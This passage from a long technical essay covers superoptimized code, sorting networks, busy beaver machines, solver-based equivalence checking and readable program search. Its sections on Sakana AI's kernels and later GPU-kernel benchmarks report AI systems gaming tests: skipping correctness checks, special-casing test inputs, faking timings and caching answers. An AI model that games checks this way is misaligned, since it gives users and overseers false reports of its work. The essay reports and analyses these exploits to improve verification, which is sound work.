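The last column matters for code that doesn't consist of whole comparators. With three or more numbers, every list of zeros and ones contains a tie. A program that used conditional moves more freely could sort every list with a tie but fail whenever all the numbers were different, and zero-one tests would not reveal the error. AlphaDev's 42-instruction sort 5 omits a copy instruction from each of four comparators, so a person would have to prove that the remaining instructions still compute minimums and maximums before relying on the 32 zero-one tests. AlphaDev tested all 541 orders instead, which made that proof unnecessary.

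Testing a sorting network on all 2ⁿ inputs of zeros and ones becomes impractical as n grows. According to jix.one, checking a network is co-NP-complete, so no one knows a method that is much faster for every network. In practice, logic solvers can handle many networks that are too large for exhaustive tests.

A reader can easily check a sorting network and still not understand the rationale for its design. People found the best known networks for up to 12 numbers by systematic trial and error, while those for 13 or more came from computer searches, often ones that imitate evolution. Kenneth Batcher's odd-even merge sort follows a simple plan that works for every size. It sorts each half of the list, then merges the halves. For 16 numbers it needs 63 comparators, 5% more than the 60 in the best known network.

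*Depth-13 Sorting Networks for 28 Channels* (Wang, 2025) describes a network that is only partly explained. It has 13 layers, each a group of comparators that can run at the same time. For 16 of the 28 numbers, the first five layers come from an older network with a clear structure. If the 16 positions are numbered in binary from 0000 to 1111, each of the first four layers compares positions that differ in one digit. After those layers, the number at 0001 is no larger than the one at 0011 or 0101, because both positions have a one wherever 0001 does. The numbers at 0001 and 0010 could still be in either order, so the fifth layer compares them, along with other pairs of positions that have equally many ones.

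For the remaining 12 numbers, Wang generated 2,164 ways to start and kept the four that left the fewest arrangements of zeros and ones. The best left 34 of the 4,096 possible arrangements, compared with 13 for a finished network. The program then built the sixth layer one comparator at a time, keeping the most promising candidates at each step, and a logic solver filled in the last seven layers. A reader can learn why the network starts as it does, but the only reason given for the final layers is that the solver found them.

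Proving that a sorting network is as small as possible can be much harder than proving that it sorts. A computer can check that the 39-comparator network for 12 numbers sorts correctly with 4,096 tests. The network dates from 1969, but nobody had proved that 38 comparators were too few until *An Answer to the Bose–Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (Harder, 2020) did so with a long computer search and a formally verified program to check the result.

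### Whether a shortest program has a pattern left to explain

A theoretical argument suggests that the shortest programs should be impossible to explain, however they are built. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it, in some fixed general-purpose language. Let p be the shortest program that prints a string x, and let q be any program that prints p. A third program could print x by running q and then running its output. This program would be c bits longer than q, where c is the fixed length of the extra instructions. Since p is the shortest program that prints x, q can be at most c bits shorter than p.

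A shortest program is nearly incompressible, meaning that no description of it is much shorter than the program itself. Since a pattern would allow a shorter description, the program can have very little pattern. If explaining code means finding a pattern in it, there should be almost nothing to explain.

This reasoning applies to languages with loops and subroutines, where a pattern can be written once and reused. Superoptimizers mostly produce loop-free code, which has to include every repetition in full. For instance, one of the shortest possible programs for sorting four numbers with Ullrich and Hack's instructions is the same four-instruction pattern written five times with different registers. Similarly, four of the six instructions in the program that multiplies by 625 each multiply by 5.

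The constant c may well be larger than a dozen instructions, in which case the theorem doesn't rule out any pattern in programs this small.

A more basic problem is that a short description of a program may not explain how it works. From the phrase "the alphabetically first of the shortest programs that sort three numbers", a computer could reconstruct every instruction by searching, but a reader would learn nothing about how the program sorts them.

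An explanation can also be much longer than the code. Massalin's signum function takes up eight bytes, and the paragraph that explains it has about 120 words because it includes facts that aren't in the program, such as what the processor does with the carry. An explanation can bring in outside mathematics, as the derivation of Strassen's scheme does with three arrows in an equilateral triangle, which appear nowhere in the scheme's coefficients.

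Some details of a short program have no explanation. Ullrich and Hack's programs for sorting three numbers give a rough measure of how much is arbitrary. Specifying one of the roughly 7 × 10¹⁷ programs of the minimum length takes about 59 bits. Of these programs, 5,602 sort correctly, and choosing among them takes about 12 bits. Roughly a fifth of the information in a listing is therefore an arbitrary choice, such as which register to use for a temporary copy. A reader who looks for a reason behind every detail will waste some effort, but the other four-fifths of the information follows from the task.

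### Tiny programs with loops

The incompressibility argument should be strongest for very short programs in a language that has loops. The best-studied examples are Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. At each step, a table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, based on the machine's current state and the symbol in front of it. The machine stops when it reaches an entry marked "halt".

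In 1962 Tibor Radó asked how long a machine with n states and two symbols can run on a blank tape before it halts. He called this the busy beaver game. One of the winners with two states, A and B, has this table:

| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | write 1, move left, go to A | halt |

It halts on the sixth step. Brackets mark the position of the machine on the tape:

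| Step | State | Reads | Tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0 0 1 [0] |
| 2 | B | 0 | 0 0 [1] 1 |
| 3 | A | 1 | 0 [0] 1 1 |
| 4 | B | 0 | [0] 1 1 1 |
| 5 | A | 0 | 1 [1] 1 1 |
| 6 | B | 1 | halts |

Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, give the longest running times proved so far:

| States | Most steps before halting | Proof |
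|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | Radó, 1962 |
| 3 | 21 | Lin, 1963 |
| 4 | 107 | Brady, 1983 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 | the bbchallenge collaboration, 2024 |

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state busy beaver winner in 1989. It is easy to prove that this machine halts by running it to the end on a computer, but it was hard to prove that every five-state machine that runs longer never halts. In 1990 Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove it.

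There are nearly 17 trillion five-state tables, but most don't need separate treatment. The proof starts each machine with an empty table and fills in an entry only when the machine reaches it, which leaves 181,385,789 machines. An anonymous contributor known as mxdys completed the proof in spring 2024 with Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Blanchard and colleagues published their paper the following year as a "human readable" version.

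The proof relies mostly on deciders, programs that each settle a large family of machines. Many of them look for a set of situations that includes the starting position, that no step can leave, and that contains no halt. A machine that can't leave such a set runs forever. The figures in the paper's appendix come to this:

| How the proof settles the machine | Machines |
|---|---|
| a decider that runs it for up to 130 steps and looks for a halt or a repeating pattern | 175,318,263 |
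| other general deciders | 6,059,274 |
| a method, setting or certificate chosen for that machine | 8,239 |
| its own proof | 13 |

Even here, most programs have nothing unusual to explain. The simplest decider settles nearly 97% of them, and only 13 needed proofs of their own. Georgi Georgiev, who goes by Skelet, identified all 13 in 2003. He marked five of them as easy to prove by hand, yet none of the deciders in the final proof could handle them. A program that is hard for an algorithm to settle may therefore be fairly simple for a person to analyze.

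Like most of the others, the machine Skelet #1 eventually repeats a pattern while moving along the tape. But the pattern takes more than eight billion steps to repeat, and it doesn't begin until about 5.4 × 10⁵¹ steps have passed. No computer could reach that point one step at a time, so contributors found the pattern by working out shortcuts that skip huge numbers of steps.

Skelet #17 was the last machine to be solved. It keeps a list of whole numbers on the tape and changes them in a way related to Gray code, a method of counting in which only one binary digit changes at a time. It would halt if the first two numbers were ever zero and all the others were even, which never happens. Although this behavior can be described in a few sentences and the machine's table has only ten entries, the Coq proof that it never halts is almost 7,000 lines long. Chris Xu gave a different proof in a separate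 paper.

### Six states and an open problem

With six states, people have found machines that they can describe but not settle. The best known is Antihydra, which contributors picked out in June 2024. Its behavior comes down to a simple calculation:

1. Start with the number 8 and a tally of 0.
2. If the number is even, add 2 to the tally. If it is odd, subtract 1, or halt if the tally is already 0.
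3. Multiply the number by 3/2, rounding down, and go back to step 2.

The first few rounds go like this:

| Number | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 135 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tally afterwards | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 10 |

The machine halts only if, at some point, more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones have appeared. Nobody knows how to prove that this never happens. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved question about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number x with 3x + 1.

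Blanchard and colleagues are nevertheless almost certain that Antihydra runs forever. If odd and even numbers came up at random, the tally would tend to rise. Let x be the chance that it ever falls one point below its current value. Half the time it falls at once, and otherwise it rises by two and must then fall by three, so x = ½ + ½x³, which gives x = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. They estimate the chance that Antihydra ever halts as x raised to the power 1,073,720,885, presumably because the tally has already passed a billion. This is not a proof, because the numbers aren't random.

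People can explain what every part of Antihydra's transition table contributes to the calculation, but they can't prove whether the machine will ever halt. Superoptimized code usually has the opposite problem. AlphaTensor's 47-product scheme, for example, has been proved correct, but it comes with no rationale for its steps.

Blanchard and colleagues mention about a dozen similar six-state machines, including one that leads to the following puzzle. The pair (a, b) starts at (1, 2). At each step, it becomes (a − b, 4b + 2) if a is at least b, and (2a + 1, b − a) otherwise. The first five pairs are (1, 2), (3, 1), (2, 6), (5, 4) and (1, 18). The machine halts if the two numbers are ever equal, and nobody knows whether they will be.

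The list of unsettled six-state machines is still shrinking. In 2025 Blanchard and colleagues counted about 1,214. A bbchallenge file from April 2026 is titled *File:BB6 holdouts 1104.txt*. The bbchallenge wiki now gives 608, counting each group of equivalent machines once, and says that many of the recent solutions involved AI. A complete solution would also have to settle Antihydra.

### Why explanations have no maximum length

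No formula can be used to calculate, from a program's size, the maximum length of proof needed to show that it runs forever. Suppose there were such a formula, so that every n-state machine that never halts had a proof of this with at most f(n) symbols. A computer could then decide whether any given machine halts by checking every text up to that length. If none was a valid proof that the machine runs forever, the machine must halt. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for every machine, so no such formula exists.

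For some machines, no proof in the usual systems of mathematics can settle whether they halt. One with 748 states searches for a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics, and halts if it finds one. By a theorem of Kurt Gödel, set theory can't prove that this machine runs forever unless set theory is contradictory. Even a machine with 25 states can encode a famous problem, Goldbach's conjecture. It halts only if the conjecture is false, that is, if some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes.

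These results concern proving facts about a program, which can be hard even when the program is easy to describe. For example, the 25-state machine simply searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, but mathematicians have been unable to settle that conjecture since 1742.

Loop-free code avoids the problem. A program with k instructions finishes after at most k steps, and if its inputs contain m bits, there are only 2ᵐ possible inputs. Running the program on all of them therefore takes at most k × 2ᵐ steps, a limit anyone can calculate in advance. Massalin's signum has four instructions and one 32-bit input, so the limit is about 17 billion steps, which a modern computer can run in less than a minute.

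Even a short program can have far too many possible inputs to test them all. STOKE's Montgomery multiplication takes 256 bits of input, which gives 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible inputs. No computer could run even an 11-instruction program that many times, so a proof of correctness has to cover vast numbers of inputs at once.

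## Proving code correct without understanding it

A logic solver can cover every possible input without running the program on each one. If it proves that a superoptimized program is always right, there is a good case for using the program without reading it, just as most programmers use the machine code from their compilers without reading it. Reading is often the weaker check. If Massalin's signum had used neg in place of negx, it would have failed on one input in about four billion. A reader could easily miss that, while a solver would return the failing input. Anyone can rerun the proof, whereas each new reader has to work out the code from scratch.

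### Asking for an input that breaks the code

A register holds a fixed number of bits, so a formula can describe each bit that an instruction produces in terms of the bits it reads. Chaining these formulas from the first instruction to the last completely describes a loop-free program. To compare two programs, a checker builds the formulas for both and uses a solver to search for an input on which at least one output bit differs. Any such input is a counterexample, and if the solver proves that none exists, the programs are equivalent.

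Take the rewrite that replaces x + x with a shift of x one place to the left. For a three-bit number with bits x2, x1 and x0, the two versions compute:

| Bit of the result | x + x | x shifted left |
|---|---|---|
| lowest | x0 + x0 gives 0 and carries x0 | 0 |
| middle | x1 + x1 + x0 gives x0 and carries x1 | x0 |
| highest | x2 + x2 + x1 gives x1 | x1 |

The solver has to find bits for which 0 ≠ 0, or x0 ≠ x0, or x1 ≠ x1. There are none, so the rewrite is correct. For 64-bit numbers, the same argument needs 64 rows and covers all 2⁶⁴ inputs.

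Massalin's first equivalence check also used formulas, but they could become enormous because each one described an output directly in terms of the input bits. Modern checkers give each carry its own name, so an addition needs only a few short formulas per bit. The solver can still take impractically long on some problems.

Suppose a rewrite replaces x / 2 with a right shift that copies the sign bit. For signed numbers, the solver will find a counterexample such as x = −1, because division in C rounds toward zero and gives 0, while the shift gives −1. If the checker adds the precondition x ≥ 0, no counterexample remains, but the proof then covers only those values.

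### STOKE's validator

STOKE's validator applies this method to x86-64 code. As Schkufza and colleagues describe it, the validator assumes that both programs start with the same values, adds formulas for every instruction, and checks whether any live register or memory location can differ at the end.

Multiplication is difficult for a solver because every bit of one number can affect the result through every bit of the other. STOKE's solver could not finish on proofs involving two or more 64-bit multiplications or divisions, and some of the test programs had four. The validator therefore treats each of these operations as an unknown function, assuming only that equal inputs give equal results. It can prove that x·y + 1 equals 1 + x·y, but not that x·2 equals x + x. This simplification causes it to reject some correct rewrites but not to accept wrong ones.

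In the Montgomery multiplication kernel, STOKE replaced four small multiplications with one large one. Under that single rule the results are unrelated, so the validator should have rejected the rewrite. Schkufza and colleagues report that STOKE verified it automatically, but their description of the validator doesn't explain how.

Memory is also difficult, because two instructions may or may not use the same address, and the validator needs an extra formula for every pair of memory accesses. Twenty accesses make 190 pairs. To reduce the number of formulas, the validator assumes that programs reach the stack, the area for temporary values, only at fixed offsets from the address in one register, and the proof depends on that assumption.

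The validator also follows loops only for a set number of passes. The tutorial in the STOKE documentation uses a function that counts the ones in a 64-bit number, one bit per pass. If all the test numbers are below 2³², STOKE may replace the function with popcntl, an instruction that ignores the upper 32 bits. According to the documentation, the validator can rule this out with a bound of more than 32 passes. The default is two, which is enough only for the numbers 0 to 3. The tutorial instead relies on tests, with eight inputs to guide the search and 1,016 to check the result.

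### Alive2

STOKE is a research prototype that nobody is actively developing. Compiler developers use Alive2 to check the LLVM compiler's optimizations. It works on LLVM's intermediate language, the form code takes before LLVM turns it into machine code. According to Lopes and Regehr's *Alive2 Part 1*, the tool takes a function before and after optimization and either proves that the new version refines the old one or gives inputs that show it doesn't.

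Refinement is looser than equivalence because compilers may change what a program does when its behavior is undefined. In C, for instance, the result of adding 1 to the largest signed integer is undefined. A compiler may therefore replace `x + 1 > x` with "true", even though on most processors the sum would wrap around to a negative number, making the comparison false. An equivalence check would reject this optimization, but a refinement check accepts it.

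Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) designed Alive2 to avoid false alarms, even if that meant missing some bugs. It follows loops only up to a limit and gives up if a check takes too much time or memory. It still found 47 new bugs when they ran it on LLVM's test suite.

Memory also makes these proofs harder. Lee, Kim and colleagues point out in *An SMT Encoding of LLVM's Memory Model* that without other information, a checker must assume that any memory operation could access any object in the program, which gives the solver a huge number of cases. According to the *Alive2* documentation, the tool doesn't support optimizations that involve more than one function and may report false counterexamples for them.

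*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) calls Alive2 the state of the art but says that it misses later bugs in a loop if it follows only a few passes, and that the solver can't finish if it follows many. The paper's alternative is to write proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, where a proof can use induction to cover any number of passes. Superoptimized code seldom needs this because it is mostly loop-free.

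### What a proof leaves out

An equivalence proof shows that two programs behave the same way, so if the original has a bug, the optimized version has it too. Someone still has to read the original, which serves as the specification, although it is usually longer and plainer. The rules of the language can also be wrong. Work on Alive2 led to eight corrections to the LLVM Language Reference, the document that defines what LLVM's instructions mean.

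The specification also has to cover everything that matters. A proof that AlphaDev's sort 4 programs put four numbers in order would not show that their register lists omit r10d. A proof of the swap move holds only when the second and third values are already in order, and a programmer who reuses the code elsewhere has to know that.

Some checks depend on a theorem that somebody has to understand. Testing a routine that sorts seven numbers on every possible ordering, including ties, takes 47,293 inputs. Mankowitz and colleagues reduced this to 128 lists of zeros and ones by proving a version of the zero-one principle for assembly code. Anyone who relies on those 128 tests also relies on the theorem and on the code having the form the theorem requires.

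A proof of correctness doesn't show that code is fast. For a programming competition problem, one of its other tasks, AlphaDev produced a 29-instruction program that was faster than the 13-instruction human solution because it replaced multiplications with additions and subtractions. Speed also varies between processors, as it did with AlphaDev's C++ sorting routines.

After someone edits the code, the old proof no longer applies. Running the solver again will show whether the new version is correct, and a counterexample may help locate a mistake. But the solver can't show which instruction to change to get a different result, so a programmer still needs to know the rationale for the code.

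### VarInt decoding

AlphaDev's developers also used it on two tasks where they judged the results by tests. One was decoding VarInt, a format that stores smaller whole numbers in fewer bytes. Each byte holds seven bits of the number, starting with the lowest seven, and its top bit is 1 if another byte follows. The number 300 becomes 10101100 00000010. Dropping the top bits and reversing the order of the bytes gives 0000010 0101100, which is 300 in binary.

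A decoder normally needs one instruction to test the top bit and another to clear it. AlphaDev combined them by adding −2^(7B), where B is the number of bytes read so far. For 300, this works as follows:

| Bytes read | Value so far | Number added | Result | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 172 | −128 | 44 | 1, so another byte follows |
| 2 | 44 + 256 = 300 | −16,384 | −16,084 | 0, so this was the last byte |

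Mankowitz and colleagues call this the "VarInt assignment move" and explain that it sets a flag if the top bit is 1 and also clears that bit. They don't mention that the addition corrupts the value when the top bit is 0. The program must therefore keep a copy of 300 or add 16,384 back, and a programmer who reused the trick would need to know that.

AlphaDev's reward for correctness came from test inputs with known outputs. The decoder reads up to five bytes, which can take 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) values, so a program could pass the tests and still be wrong on other inputs. A solver could check the program against every possible input, because the right answer is exact, the input has only 40 bits, and the existing decoder could serve as the specification.

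### A hash function with no right answer

The other task was the hash function for strings of 9 to 16 bytes. An equivalence check would be little use because the new function is meant to give different results from the old one, so its developers relied on testing it for collisions and running it on real workloads.

In the online discussion of AlphaDev, one critic argued that no test suite could be complete. A hash function trained on the tests will pass them, but other people can still find inputs that collide. The critic wanted a provably small chance of collision for any two different inputs, with the chance taken over a random seed that the program picks in advance.

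A simple function of this kind multiplies the input x by a, adds b, and takes the remainder after division by p. Here p is a prime number larger than any input, and the program picks a and b at random, with a between 1 and p − 1. Two different inputs x and y cannot collide at this stage, because a(x − y) would have to be a multiple of p, and p is prime and divides neither factor. A table has far fewer than p places, so the program then reduces the result further. A standard proof shows that in a table with m places, any two different inputs collide with a probability of at most 1/m.

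Another commenter replied that most programs don't need such a guarantee. A function with slightly more collisions may be better if it runs faster, and only a benchmark can show whether it is. The engineer who had reviewed AlphaDev's hashing work said the team had tried the function in production and had not withdrawn it.

Both positions are reasonable, but in different situations. A collision slows a hash table without making its answers wrong, so real workloads are good evidence of how it will handle ordinary data. They are weak evidence of how it will handle colliding inputs that an attacker sends to overload a server, and the critic's bound protects better against those.

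### Sakana AI's kernels

Tests are weaker evidence when a search can exploit their gaps. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system in which language models write and repeatedly improve kernels for graphics processors (GPUs). It used KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks, each to write a faster replacement for some code in PyTorch, a library for neural networks. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported improvements on 186 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times and speed-ups of 50 times or more on a few. They also released more than 17,000 kernels labelled "verified", meaning their outputs had matched PyTorch's in tests.

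Outsiders found the problem within days. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and noticed that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), Sakana AI confirmed this, said the system could also exploit weaknesses in the tasks, and apologized. In another announcement, quoted on the notes page *AI CUDA Engineer*, the company thanked readers who had tested the kernels, so finding the flaw probably took both reading and running the code.

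Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's developers, describes a common flaw of this general kind, in which a kernel does no work but the evaluation reads its output from memory that still holds PyTorch's correct answer.

Sakana AI's researchers later built a stricter benchmark, described in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a revised system on 200 of the KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. Some kernels for those flawed tasks had appeared to be 50 to 120 times as fast as PyTorch.

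They also had language models read the kernels and predict which would fail. On sets in which half the kernels were correct, the models were right 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the type of error. The predictions were useful for deciding which kernels to test first but too unreliable to replace the tests.

### Later findings on GPU kernels

Other groups have since found similar problems. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The test inputs contained no negative numbers, so the kernel returned its input unchanged and appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch. It took this shortcut only when the input had the same dimensions as the test data, and ran correct code for any other size.

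The ReLU kernel shows how hard it is to fix the tests. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) treats the Sakana case as a gap between what a kernel is supposed to do and what the benchmark checks, and recommends testing on input sizes the kernel's author hasn't seen. This kernel would pass such a test. Zhang and colleagues instead kept the sizes the same and changed the input values, for example by reversing their signs, which exposes the kernel immediately. An equivalence check would also expose it, since any negative number is a counterexample, and so would reading the code.

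Zhang and colleagues tested kernels from seven language models. Under the usual rules, the best model's kernels were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch, but under stricter rules only 0.88 times as fast. Most of the drop came from making the comparison fairer by letting PyTorch use faster hardware that is standard on recent GPUs. The stricter rules also included new inputs, which alone changed the results for 11.6% of the problems. Some of the resulting failures were ordinary numerical bugs rather than tricks.

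They then had two language models read the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six, and a manual review found that four of these exploited the tests. That is less than 1% of the kernels, so better tests had already removed most of the problem. The count excludes exploits that only one model flagged and any that both missed.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another benchmark, rejected 589 kernels, or 14.5% of all submissions, using a combination of checks during the run and language models that read the code. Its four most common exploits would not all be visible to an equivalence check:

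| What the kernel did | Share of submissions | Would a proof of correct output expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| calculated with less precise numbers | 6.4% | only if the specification limits rounding errors |
| replaced the functions that measure time | 3.3% | no, because the output can be correct |
| did some of its work where the timer didn't record it | 2.5% | no, for the same reason |
| stored a correct answer and returned it again during timing | 1.6% | only if the proof covers repeated calls |

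The KernelBench developers suggest checking for false speed claims by comparing the reported time with the hardware's limit. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. An Nvidia H100 GPU can do at most about 990 trillion a second in the number format they use, so the job needs at least 0.138 milliseconds, and any shorter time must be wrong. This check requires no knowledge of the code, but it misses smaller exaggerations. The developers still "strongly recommend carefully inspecting" any high-scoring output, because new exploits kept appearing after they had fixed the known ones.

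Some researchers now review other people's code before using their results. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its system with Sakana AI's published kernels on 59 problems. For each problem, the researchers reviewed the fastest kernel that had passed Sakana AI's tests. If it exploited the benchmark or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest.

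### Which code needs a reader

A short, loop-free routine with an exact specification needs only a proof of correctness and a speed measurement before a program can use it, even if no one understands how it works. Examples include Massalin's signum routine and AlphaTensor's multiplication schemes, which a computer can check against a fixed list of equations. If the processor changes, the code's owner can rerun the search and the proof instead of editing the code. VarInt decoding could also qualify if someone ran the equivalence check.

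If people expect to modify or adapt code, someone needs to understand its rationale. This applies to the C++ versions of AlphaDev's sorting routines, because other programmers maintain the library that contains them and may want to use the helper functions elsewhere. Someone always needs to read the specification and its preconditions, because a solver's proof assumes they are correct.

Most machine-written GPU kernels still need a human reader for now. They contain loops and floating-point arithmetic, which make complete proofs difficult, and a proof that the output is correct would not rule out tricks that only falsify the timing. Reading thousands of kernels is impractical, but the most impressive claims often come from a few unusually fast ones, which people can read.

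## Searching for code that people can read

With most superoptimizers, any explanation comes after the search, as when AlphaDev's developers translated its assembly code into C++ by hand. Other researchers have built readability, or something close to it, into the search. They have ranked correct answers by simplicity, turned individual discoveries into general rules, searched in languages that programmers already read, and had language models write the code. Each approach usually sacrifices speed or limits the range of programs it can handle.

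### Choosing the simplest correct answer

When a search finds several correct programs, it can return the simplest. Heule, Schkufza and colleagues (2016), in *Stratified Synthesis*, did this for a problem that anyone who wants to prove things about machine code has to solve. A checker such as STOKE's validator needs a formula for what each x86-64 instruction does, and people had often written these formulas by hand, with great effort. Heule and colleagues had a program work them out. (This is Stefan Heule, not the Marijn Heule who collected 3×3 matrix schemes.)

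The program starts with a small set of instructions whose formulas are known. It runs a new instruction on a real processor with many inputs, then searches for a short program of known instructions that gives the same results. The formula for that program becomes the formula for the new instruction, which joins the known set and can help explain others.

Several programs may fit. If a solver finds an input on which two of them differ, running the instruction on that input shows which one is wrong. The remaining programs are ranked by their formulas, starting with the one that has the fewest unknown functions, which STOKE's validator uses for 64-bit multiplication. Ties go to the formula with the fewest operations that slow a solver down, such as multiplying two variables, and then to the one with the fewest operations overall.

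Suppose two programs match the instruction that flips every bit of x. One takes the exclusive or of x and a row of ones, and the other negates x and subtracts 1. Neither contains an unknown function or a multiplication, so the exclusive or is preferred because it uses one operation instead of two. Preferring fewer operations is the only one of the three rules that has much to do with readers. Avoiding unknown functions and multiplications keeps the formulas precise and quick to use in proofs.

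Where hand-written formulas existed, the learned ones were equivalent except for 58 instructions, where the hand-written formula was wrong. Heule and colleagues also report that the learned formulas were similar in size. Similar size is a rough sign that people could read them, but it doesn't replace testing them with readers.

The trade-off was limited coverage. According to Shape of Code's *Learning a cpu's instruction set* (2018), 51 base instructions and 11 templates led to about 1,795 of a possible 3,683 formulas, a little under half.

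A superoptimizer could break ties in a similar way. Choosing the clearest of Ullrich and Hack's shortest programs for sorting three numbers would not make the code longer, but it might make it slower, because those programs differ in speed.

### From one find to a general rule

The superoptimizer Souper works on LLVM's intermediate language, where there are no registers or flags to keep track of. Sasnauskas, Ketema and colleagues (2017), in *A Synthesizing Superoptimizer*, describe how it takes a value that a program computes and asks a solver for a cheaper way to get it, first with no new instructions, then with one, and so on. This is one of their examples:

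```
switch (a % 4) {
  case 0: a += 3; break;
  case 1: a += 2; break;
  case 2: a += 1; break;
}
return a & 3;
```

The last line returns the remainder of a after division by 4. Each case raises that remainder to 3, and no case applies if it is already 3. Souper therefore replaces the whole calculation with the number 3.

This is easy to follow, but Souper found about 7,900 distinct optimizations when Sasnauskas and colleagues used it to build LLVM itself, and it applied them 85,000 times. The first compilation of a program with Souper was often 5 to 25 times slower than usual, although Souper stores its results for later use. Nobody is likely to read 7,900 rewrites, and most of them apply only to code with exactly the same constants.

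Compiler developers deal with this by generalizing. They look at one rewrite, work out which details matter, and write a rule that covers similar code. Mukherjee and Regehr (2024), in *Hydra*, consider this the step where developers are most likely to make mistakes, and built a tool to do it for them. Their main example starts with a rewrite of the kind Souper produces:

| Step | Rewrite |
|---|---|
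| As found | if y isn't 0, (y − 42) × 2048 becomes (y − 42) shifted left by 11 |
| Remove what doesn't matter | z × 2048 becomes z shifted left by 11, for any 64-bit z |
| Shrink the numbers to four bits | z × 2 becomes z shifted left by 1 |
| Replace constants with symbols | z × C becomes z shifted left by D |
| Express D in terms of C | z × C becomes z shifted left by log₂(C) |
| Add a precondition | the same, if C is a power of two |
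| Allow other sizes | the same, for numbers of any width |

Hydra shrinks the numbers because a solver can check four-bit arithmetic much faster than 64-bit arithmetic. At the end it has to check the rule again at every width up to 64, since a rule can hold only at small widths. Mukherjee and Regehr give the extreme case that x × y equals the bitwise "and" of x and y when both are single bits, but not when they are wider.

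Hydra expresses one constant in terms of others by trying formulas that fit the original example and having the solver reject those that are wrong for other values. For example, when (x + 5) − (y + 1) is rewritten as x − y + 4, the 4 fits both 5 − 1 and the exclusive or of 5 and 1. With 1 and 2 in place of 5 and 1, subtraction gives the correct value, −1, but the exclusive or gives 3, so the solver rejects it.

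The finished rule shows which parts of the code can change and under what condition. For the multiplication, this is most of a rationale. It omits only the reason the code works, which is that each left shift doubles a number.

Mukherjee and Regehr tried Hydra on 40 optimizations that people had requested in LLVM's issue tracker, and it fully generalized 30 of them. Of the other ten, four needed conditions too complex for Hydra to find, three could not be proved for all widths, and three timed out.

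Generalizing rewrites also leaves far fewer of them to read. Souper produced 26,162 distinct rewrites from a standard set of test programs. Hydra generalized them, and Mukherjee and Regehr removed the rules that LLVM couldn't check and those that other rules covered, which left 196. The ten most-used general rules applied 442,860 times, compared with 18,695 for the ten most-used specific ones.

Using the rules slowed the compiler by about 4%, or by less than 0.5% with only the best 100. The compiled programs ran about as fast as with LLVM's hand-written rules, except for one that depended on a kind of rewrite Hydra doesn't attempt. Hydra's limited coverage is a bigger drawback than the slowdown. It handles only integers, and about a quarter of the rules it derived from Souper's output have preconditions that LLVM can't check.

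Even a general rule can mislead if its precondition is missing. One of the requested optimizations replaces (x − 1) shifted right by one place with x shifted right by one place, provided that x is odd. The general version in the *Hydra* paper omits this condition, without which the rewrite fails for x = 2, where the results are 0 and 1. The paper instead gives a condition on the constants that excludes the original example and nearly all others. This is probably a misprint, since Hydra checks its rules with Alive2, but a programmer who copied the printed rule would get nothing useful.

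### Searching in a high-level language

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind announced in 2023, searches for Python functions, so its output needs no translation from assembly. A language model writes a short function, and an evaluator runs it and scores the result. The model gets the best functions back as examples to improve on.

One of its problems concerns cap sets. These are sets of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three different vectors add up to zero, modulo 3, in every position. For vectors of length two, the largest cap sets have four members. One such set contains (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Three of these vectors add up to zero in a position only if they all have the same entry there, and no three of them agree in both positions.

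FunSearch's developers used it to find sets of vectors from which mathematicians build large cap sets. When they read one of its programs for vectors of length 12, they noticed that it treated the 12 entries as four groups of three. Rotating the entries within any group, so that 0, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2, 0, left the set unchanged. They then searched only for sets with this symmetry, which let them handle larger problems and improve on their own result.

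A group of three entries has 27 possible values, but only 11 if rotations count as the same. For length 12, that reduces the number of possible vectors to consider from 27⁴ (531,441) to 11⁴ (14,641). People found this symmetry by reading a short function, although a plain list of the vectors would have had it too.

AlphaEvolve, a successor from 2025, applies the same idea to longer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as a loop that imitates natural selection, in which a language model changes some of the better programs and an evaluator, which the user typically provides, scores the new ones. AlphaEvolve can also consider a program's length and complexity, but according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), it uses these to keep its collection of programs varied, while the score measures performance.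 It may therefore keep a short program because it differs from the others, whether or not people can read it.

A readable program can also produce an unreadable result. AlphaEvolve wrote a Python search procedure that produced the 48-product scheme for 4×4 matrices as a table of coefficients. A reader can understand how the search works without learning why 48 products are enough.

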